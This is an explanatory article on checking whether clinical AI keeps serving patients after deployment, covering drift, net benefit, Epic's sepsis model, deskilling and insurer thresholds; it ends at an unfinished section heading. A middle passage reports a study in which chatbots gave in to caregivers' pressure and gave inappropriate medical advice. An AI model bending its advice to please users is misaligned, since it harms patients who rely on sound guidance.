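# Checking that medical AI keeps serving patients as it gains autonomy and scope

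## What does it mean for medical AI to keep serving patients?

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that informs or makes decisions about a patient's care or access to care. Hospitals use it to detect when patients are getting worse and to help read scans, doctors use it to draft their notes, and many people ask it about their symptoms with no doctor present. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Much other clinical AI never goes through FDA review.

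A system that helped patients when it came into use may later stop helping them. The software, the patients or the surrounding care may change, and the organisations that run the system have their own interests. To judge whether it still serves patients, we first need terms to describe these systems and what patients stand to gain or lose.

### Five kinds of clinical AI

A risk score estimates how likely an event is. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses nurses' record-keeping to update hospital patients' risk scores every hour. Nurses check more often on patients they are worried about, and the pattern of their entries can show their concern before the patient's vital signs change. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that the system cut the risk of death by over 35% in a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients. According to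 NEJM Clinician, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the score, compared with 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Few randomised trials of clinical AI have measured deaths.

An image reader looks for signs of disease in scans or photographs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

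An AI scribe records the consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to correct. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* described a study at five US hospitals that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who had scribes with 6,770 who did not. Scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day.

Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, often for patients directly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets US users connect their medical records to the company's chatbot. Americans turn to chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results, among other things, and nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful, as Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center. (Finding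 an answer helpful is of course compatible with the answer being wrong.)

A prescribing agent goes further and issues the prescription. "Agent" here means software that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pilot in Utah where a prescribing agent processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

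### When is an output right?

Checking whether an output is right or wrong requires a later or independent finding, called the ground truth. In breast screening, part of the ground truth emerges slowly, through interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% either way. So AI-supported screening still missed about 20 in every 100 cancers, and about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. These figures describe radiologists and software working together, which is what matters to the women, but they don't measure the software alone.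 There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the trial firmly showed that AI-supported screening did no worse on this measure.

A risk score produces a probability, so it also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. Of 100 patients to whom a well-calibrated score gives a 10% risk, about ten go on to have the event. A score can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it reports double each patient's true risk. Calibration also matters for a prescribing agent. LaRocco and colleagues want such an agent to halt and pass the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, and an overconfident agent will fail to halt when it should.

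Ground truth contains errors too, particularly when it is another person's opinion. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the cases where the AI and a human disagreed, the human was wrong.

### Autonomy and scope

Autonomy means how far a system's output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. CPT, the code set US clinicians use for billing, includes a usable scale. *CPT Appendix S*, which the American Medical Association's panel revised in May 2026, divides what it calls autonomous software into three levels. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject. Level II software gives the clinician a reasonable opportunity to stop it before it acts,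 for example after an alert. Level III software starts the treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Clinicians still oversee Level III software, but typically by reviewing its performance over many interventions.

The American Medical Association counts even Level I as autonomous, because the software reaches its conclusion alone. An older edition of its taxonomy, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), gives retinal imaging as its example of a reading that needs no physician's interpretation. But at Level I nothing happens to the patient until a clinician agrees, so it is the lowest level. The big step is from Level I to Level II, because a Level II action goes ahead even if a busy clinician ignores the screen, while a Level I recommendation does not.

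Hospitals tend to use other terms. Poursoltan and colleagues use "human in the loop" when staff review each output before it is used, and "human on the loop" when the software acts first and staff check some of its actions afterwards. This later check helps if the error can still be corrected, but it is not a veto, as the phrase "on the loop" might suggest. Poursoltan and colleagues call a system automated when it does the task at scale and refers only cases that meet set criteria to people. They do not treat automation as the natural goal, and they expect human review of every output to remain the right arrangement for many uses.

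Chatbots are hard to place on the ladder. They have high autonomy by the definition above because their advice reaches patients without a clinician's approval, even though only giving advice sounds like the bottom rung. Patients are left to check the advice themselves.

A system's scope is the range of patients, conditions and tasks it is used for, which is separate from its autonomy. As Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, an older image-reading system might find lung cancer on a CT scan but be useless for a mammogram, whereas a general-purpose model may be used for hundreds or thousands of different tasks. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise lists a system's "clinical operating domain" separately from its level of autonomy.

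An AI's autonomy can grow while its scope stays the same, and vice versa. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off, varying only what it would prescribe and to whom. The prescribers' support depended heavily on scope. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. For new prescriptions, support was 5% or lower.

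### What patients' interests cover

Patients want better health, and they want to avoid harm on the way to it. They have goals of their own, such as staying at home or keeping clear of a drug that makes them drowsy. They also have an interest in fair access, meaning care on the same terms as other people get. Members of the British public raised several of these when the Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 of them for a national commission on AI regulation. Accuracy was their top priority, and they also wanted human oversight and no worse care for any group, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). (The MHRA is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's regulator of drugs and devices.)

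These interests can conflict. Patients monitored by CONCERN were roughly 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. For most of them, the transfer was presumably part of how the system saved lives, but for a frail patient who has asked to stay out of intensive care, it is a loss. Similarly, a screening programme that lowers its threshold for suspicion finds more disease but also sends more healthy people for biopsies.

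Personal goals are the hardest of the four to measure. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, judge health AI on accuracy, safety and usefulness, and show that an answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. An accurate answer can be dangerous if it gives precise details that help someone harm themselves, and an answer that is both accurate and safe can be too complicated to act on. They consider it nearly impossible to capture an answer's full value to a particular person, given that person's preferences and circumstances. Routine checks will therefore tend to count deaths and errors and miss whether patients got what they hoped for.

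Hospitals, insurers and vendors have interests that can differ from those of patients. Clinicians using AI scribes saw half a patient more per week and brought in about $167 more a month. A commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* warned that hospitals may squander the saved time on more visits instead of better care. That worry is fair, although patients who get the extra appointments may be glad of them. Insurers save money when a system turns down a request for treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. Vendors of consumer products may profit from longer use, and *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) argues that the tension between engagement and long-term wellbeing is sharpest in mental health. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that what benefits industry will not always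 benefit patients, and proposes that developers use the measures patients value most. Both papers make arguments about incentives, but neither shows how often patients lose out.

A patient's stated preference can also differ from what would benefit them medically, so an AI can do what a patient asks and still fail to serve them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 450 cases about older adults, children and animals, built from clinical guidelines and reference works. A simulated caregiver consulted a chatbot for up to five exchanges, either neutrally or while pressing for a course that the guidelines rate as worse, with the facts about the patient unchanged. Among cases that a model had answered appropriately when asked neutrally, this pressure raised the share that went wrong by 10 to 51 percentage points over neutral conversation,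 depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases at the first reply and in 70.2% by the fifth. In one conversation it offered acid-suppressing medicine that a baby with ordinary spit-up did not need, while still stating its clinical objections. Another language model judged the conversations, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of them also saw more switching under pressure.

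In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers also had the patient express the wish, and the effect was about the same as when it came from the patient's adult child. The two wishes ought to carry different weight. An adult who turns down an effective treatment is exercising one of the interests listed above, but a daughter's inconvenience is not one of those interests, and professional guidance tells people who decide for someone else to follow that person's known wishes or best interests. Some of the responses that the benchmark scores as failures are less clear-cut. Caregivers who stressed what they could realistically manage changed the models' responses most, and a plan that nobody can carry out doesn't help the patient. The sensible standard seems to be that a system may adapt its plan to what people want and can do, as long as it doesn't slant its account of the evidence to match.

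### Three questions that can have different answers

A medical AI system still serves patients if it remains accurate, continues to benefit them, and puts their interests first. Performance drift is a change over time in accuracy or calibration. Drift in benefit is a change in how much patients gain compared with care without the system. A shift away from patient welfare is a change in the system's decisions that favours another party's interests over the patient's.

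An invented case shows how these can differ. A chain of clinics photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and its software picks out those with retinal damage and ranks them for treatment. In the first year, 100 of the 1,000 people screened have the disease. The software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. The worst cases go first, and everyone gets treatment within two weeks.

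Three years later, eye specialists re-examine that year's patients and find the same 90% and 95%. But several of the doctors who gave the treatment have left, and the wait is now eight months. Some patients permanently lose sight while they wait, so early detection did little for them. The chain has also changed a setting so that patients with the best-paying insurance go first. A report on accuracy would show neither problem. If the chain hired more doctors, the wait would shorten and patients would again be better off on average, but those with the best-paying insurance would still go first.

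Conversely, Poursoltan and colleagues note that if a risk score prompts staff to prevent the events it predicts, its predictions will look less accurate even though patients are benefiting.

### Why one approval cannot settle them

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Most AI devices reached the US market because the agency found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, in intended use, technology and performance testing. That finding mainly concerns the device's accuracy on the date of the decision. In the invented case, the chain's software might have passed again three years later, because its readings were as accurate as before and only the waiting list and a setting had changed.

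Software that changes makes the problem worse. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the British commission's conclusion that current rules suit more static products, whereas AI products may change rapidly and depend on "the data, workflows, people and organisations around them". Some clinical AI never goes through approval. US law excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, and UK guidance excludes scribes that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician to review.

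The checking therefore has to continue after the system goes into use, and four parties could do it. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device and controls its updates. The deployer is the hospital, practice or company that uses the system in care, and usually holds the records of what happened to patients afterwards. The clinician treats the individual patient and, on the lower rungs of the ladder, can refuse what the software proposes. The regulator is the public body that lets devices onto the market and can act against unsafe ones. None of them sees everything, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that data kept inside separate organisations may limit monitoring. The commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to specify who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment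 responsibilities".

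## How can a system's benefit fade after it is put into use?

Clinical AI can work well for a long time before it gets worse. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study of four models that predicted which emergency patients would die in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for over a year after training and then gradually declined. Other systems get worse suddenly after a software update. Some remain just as accurate but benefit patients less, because the disease has become rarer or staff have stopped reading the alerts.

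### Changes in patients and disease

A prediction model uses facts about a patient (X), such as age and blood results, to estimate the probability of an outcome (Y). The probability of Y given X is written P(Y|X). The model's estimate is based on past patients, and future patients may differ from them in several ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes, but any given set of inputs carries the same risk as before. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. This would do no harm if the model estimated everyone's risk correctly, but its estimates for 40-year-olds are based on little data because the training set included few of them. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give an example from the pandemic in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, which reports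 the view of an expert group hosted by the MHRA. Many cancer screening programmes paused, and when they resumed, more of the people screened had advanced disease. Models then needed new cut-offs to stay accurate.

In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but sick and healthy people each look the same as before. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use seasonal flu as their example. A cough and a fever point to flu more strongly in January than in July, so a model trained on winter patients will overestimate the risk in summer. A model can also underestimate risk. Guan and colleagues describe a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hospital where 20% have it, the model's predicted risks will be too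 low.

In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes. This can happen because experts redefine the disease. If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, a patient just above the new threshold now has diabetes, although nothing about the patient has changed. It can also happen because something the model has no data on changes. Early models for diagnosing COVID-19 had no input for vaccination, so after the vaccines arrived, the same symptoms and test results could mean something different. Rotalinti and colleagues classify this as covariate drift because vaccination is a hidden variable. But concept drift seems the better name, because the model's inputs are the same and the correct answer has changed.

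The labels matter because recalibration can often fix a change in disease frequency, whereas a changed link between inputs and outcome may require retraining. The changes tend to occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse. Both the frequency of kidney injury and its links to the inputs had changed.

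### How a rarer disease can turn benefit into harm

Label shift is easy to miss because sensitivity and specificity can stay exactly the same. To see the loss, one has to weigh the patients the system helps against the ones it troubles for nothing. Net benefit does this in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1−p)

Here n is the number of patients assessed, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and p is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors and patients agree that treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, they are willing to treat nine people who don't have the disease to treat one who does. So p/(1−p) is 1/9, and each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive.

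Take a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and use it on 10,000 patients.

| | 5% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 100 |
| True positives | 400 | 80 |
| False positives | 950 | 990 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 30% | 7.5% |
| Net benefit | +0.029 | −0.003 |

At 5% prevalence, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about +0.029, equivalent to finding 29 sick patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. At 1%, it is 0.008 − 0.099 × 1/9, or about −0.003. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so these patients would be better off if their doctors ignored the tool. This is because a flagged patient now has a 7.5% chance of being ill (fourth row of the table), and everyone had agreed that treatment isn't worthwhile below 10%.

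This tool stops being beneficial when fewer than about 1.4% of patients have the disease. Raising the cut-off might restore the benefit, so the harm comes from not changing the cut-off as the disease gets rarer. The tool also does worse than treating everyone if more than a third of patients have the disease, as might happen in an outbreak.

The result also depends on p, which is a judgment about how bad the treatment is compared with the disease. If a gentler treatment lowered p to 5%, the same tool would have a small positive net benefit even at 1% prevalence. Someone who dreads the side effects would set p higher, and the tool would stop being useful to them sooner.

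### New equipment, record systems and software

The data an AI system receives can change even when the patients do not. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation by de Vries and colleagues of an AI system for breast screening. A software update to the mammography machines slightly altered their images. The AI had not changed, but its recall rate, the share of women it picked out for further tests, tripled. To bring the rate back down, someone has to know about the update and reset the AI's cut-off for the new software. A hospital's imaging engineers may have no reason to think that a routine update affects another company's product.

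Equipment can also change without an update. Rotalinti and colleagues mention the light boxes clinics use for eye tests. As the bulbs dim over the years, patients score worse even if their eyesight hasn't changed, and the error affects any model that uses the scores.

Changes in record systems cause similar trouble. Hospitals record diagnoses in codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and the tenth revision defines some diseases differently from the ninth. A model built on the old codes may therefore give different results in a hospital that has moved to the new ones.

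A system's benefit can also fade because the AI itself changes. The vendor may make a silent update, which is one that users aren't told about. Generative tools are especially vulnerable to silent updates. A scribe or chatbot may combine a general-purpose base model, sometimes from another company, with a prompt, a standing set of written instructions. A new base model or a reworded prompt can alter every note or answer while the screen looks the same.

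Guan and colleagues cite an early example in which researchers gave GPT-4 the questions from a radiology training exam twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some answers may have changed from wrong to right, and language models can vary their answers even when nobody has updated them, so this doesn't show that a quarter of the answers got worse. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But a clinic that had tested the model in the first month could not have relied on that test a few months later.

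An update meant to improve a model can make it worse in at least two ways. Developers who tune it for one goal, such as speed or caution, may weaken its performance on something else. Retraining it on recent patients can also reduce its accuracy on older patterns, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. These losses may affect mainly rare diseases or small groups of patients, so they will hardly show in an average across all patients. In *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) describe the arrangements for monitoring silently updated models as immature. They raise this as a gap in governance and do not measure how often patients have been harmed.

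Leaving a model unchanged isn't safe either, because medical knowledge advances while the model keeps applying old criteria. The updated version of the sepsis model described next was clearly better than the original, but many hospitals had not adopted it.

### New kinds of patients, and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often widen a system's scope once it seems to work. Rotalinti and colleagues imagine a model that analyzes patients' speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers trained it on native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it across the country, it flags healthy people as impaired because of their accents.

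Something similar happened with the best-known prediction model in American hospitals, which Epic Systems, a seller of electronic record software, released in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Outside researchers who tested the model got values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

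At many hospitals the model may never have worked as well as Epic's own tests suggested, so this was not really a case of fading. Part of the gap came from how Epic identified sepsis. In 2021 a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it relied on billing codes, which are imprecise. Timing was another problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) described an evaluation on 77,000 hospital patients. The model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis, but by then their doctors already suspected sepsis, so a warning was of little use to the patients.

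In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems while the old version ran unseen in the background. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version was better at every site and on every measure. It typically warned 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

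The model's performance also varied considerably between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or far too few. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had first tuned the model to their own patients, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that skips this step.

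Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham's hospitals. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition the model was trained on, the AUROC for predictions up to eight hours ahead was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that tested the model only in its emergency department and then used it everywhere would see worse performance than in its test.

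Late warnings remain a problem, though a smaller one than before. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding predictions made after the first antibiotics or blood cultures did not cause such a drop, and Wong and colleagues found only small drops in similar checks.

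The common claim that Epic's sepsis model doesn't work is still fair for the old version but out of date for the new one. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one. The weakness extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. TechTarget reported that none of them averaged an AUROC above 0.79 across the review's 22 studies, although those studies dealt almost entirely with the older versions. Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's set out to test whether the new sepsis model saves lives.

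### Better ordinary care

Patients also gain less from a system when care without it improves, even if the software works as well as ever.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

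Where doctors already find a lot of adenomas, AI seems to add much less. A trial with 1,373 patients, reported in the conference collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found a detection rate of 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help doctors find sessile serrated lesions, another growth that can become cancerous, in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reported a similar trial in which AI was no worse than ordinary colonoscopy but not clearly better at the main task. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found advanced ones about as often without AI.

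Both trials took place where detection was already high, so they don't show what happens at a single clinic as its doctors improve. Still, it is reasonable to expect that the clinic will gain less from the software as they do. Doctors' experience may also matter separately from their starting detection rate. A Norwegian study, discussed below, found that AI helped beginners but not experienced doctors, even though the beginners were already finding more polyps than the experienced doctors.

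### Alert fatigue and over-reliance

The people who use a system change too. Some start to ignore it, and others come to trust it too much.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many false ones. The new Epic model could plausibly cause it. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure how nurses and doctors responded to the alerts, so they have not shown that the model causes alert fatigue.

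A fall in disease frequency makes this worse. In the worked example above, the tool gives about 2.4 false alarms for each true alarm when 5% of patients have the disease, and about 12 when 1% have it. If staff start ignoring alerts as a result, they will miss some of the true ones, and the net-benefit formula will overstate the benefit because it assumes they act on every alert.

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting the system's output without enough checking. Some experiments suggest that people look less carefully when they have help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps, and another in which mammogram readers became worse at finding cancer when they expected AI support.

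Over-reliance may do little damage while the system is accurate, but it becomes more dangerous if the system drifts after users have come to trust it. A doctor who would have caught a strange result in the first month may accept it after two years of good ones. In the imagined Alzheimer's example, some doctors trust the speech model's result even though the patient has done well on ordinary memory tests.

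Some doctors never come to like the software. In the Norwegian study mentioned above, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that some doctors found the sound signal disturbing and the false markings tiring. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors may be less keen on such software and so use it less effectively.

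### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. This matters when the software is unavailable, but it also affects safety when the software is in use, because doctors who have lost the skill are less able to notice its mistakes.

The main evidence is the study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, which began using AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while the doctors got used to it. The comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 in their careers.

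Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no improvement on the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had any AI. Someone who looked only at the period after the AI arrived would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect randomised trials as well. If doctors in a trial alternate between working with AI and without it, and get worse at working without it, the trial will make the AI look better than it is.

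This result calls for caution because the researchers did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, and other conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been rushed, but the researchers could not check because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those centres had simply had a few lucky months beforehand. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas after the change as before, although these were rare enough that a modest drop could have gone unseen. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted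 in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. It seems more likely that they paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to AI become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading word for what happened, and the effect might be easier to reverse.

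Later studies have not found the same drop. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so procedures with and without AI went on side by side, as in Poland. The detection rate without AI did not fall. Doctors who started with high rates kept them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill caused by AI.

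Pedersen and colleagues compared 5,013 colonoscopies done by thirteen Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no different from the first. The six experienced doctors stayed at 27% to 28% throughout. The researchers found no sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI.

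This conflicts with the Polish result less directly than it might seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a drop confined to small adenomas. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so a modest loss is hard to rule out for that group.

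An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The Japanese and Norwegian results make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely on present evidence, at least in colonoscopy. A temporary lapse of attention on days without AI remains quite possible. There is some evidence that AI helps trainees build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

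## How can decisions move away from patients' welfare without looking less accurate?

An accuracy figure measures how well a system's outputs match what its developers chose to predict. It doesn't measure whether that target matters to patients, how the organisation uses each score, or who makes money from the result. Decisions can therefore shift to favour someone other than the patient while accuracy stays the same. This can be deliberate, but it can also happen without anyone noticing, including the people who benefit.

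### Predicting costs instead of need

Health is hard to record, so developers often train a model to predict a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of how a proxy went wrong in an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

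But Black patients often had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. As *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* recounts, Obermeyer's team estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

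The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were. Predicting cost makes sense for an insurer that wants to spend less next year, but a sick person who has never been able to get much care needs a programme that selects patients based on illness.

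Obermeyer's team also built a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* makes the broader claim that cost-based algorithms create disparities for tens of millions of patients. Many people may have had scores from such algorithms, but Obermeyer's study measured the gap at only one centre.

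### Moving a threshold

An organisation can also keep the same model but change how it uses the scores. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for home nursing, and its perfectly calibrated model estimates each patient's chance of needing the care.

| Model's estimate | Patients | Patients who need the care |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
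| 10% | 100 | 10 |

In the first year, the insurer approves every request that scores above 40%. The next year, it is over budget and raises the cut-off to 60%. The model and the mix of patients are the same.

| | Cut-off of 40% | Cut-off of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 200 | 400 |
| Refused patients who needed the care | 40 | 140 |
| Approved patients who didn't need it | 200 | 100 |
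| Share of decisions that were right | 76% | 76% |

The insurer could truthfully report that the model's calibration and AUROC had not changed and that 76% of its decisions were still right. Yet the new cut-off would deny 100 more patients nursing they needed, while avoiding 100 unnecessary approvals. The percentage of right decisions stays the same because it counts both errors equally, even though a wrongful refusal matters more to someone who can't wash or dress without help. The change would show up as a fall in sensitivity from 94% to 78%, but only if the insurer calculates sensitivity for its decisions and publishes it.

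Raising a cut-off can be justified. If there are only enough nurses for 600 patients, the scores are a reasonable way to choose them. But in the net-benefit formula, the cut-off represents a judgment about when treatment is worthwhile for the patient. An insurer that sets the cut-off by its budget is replacing that judgment with a different one, and patients and doctors should at least know that.

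A company could change a generative chatbot's advice without adjusting any numbers, by adding a line to the chatbot's standing instructions that tells it to suggest the company's own clinics first. The chatbot's medical facts would be as accurate as before.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

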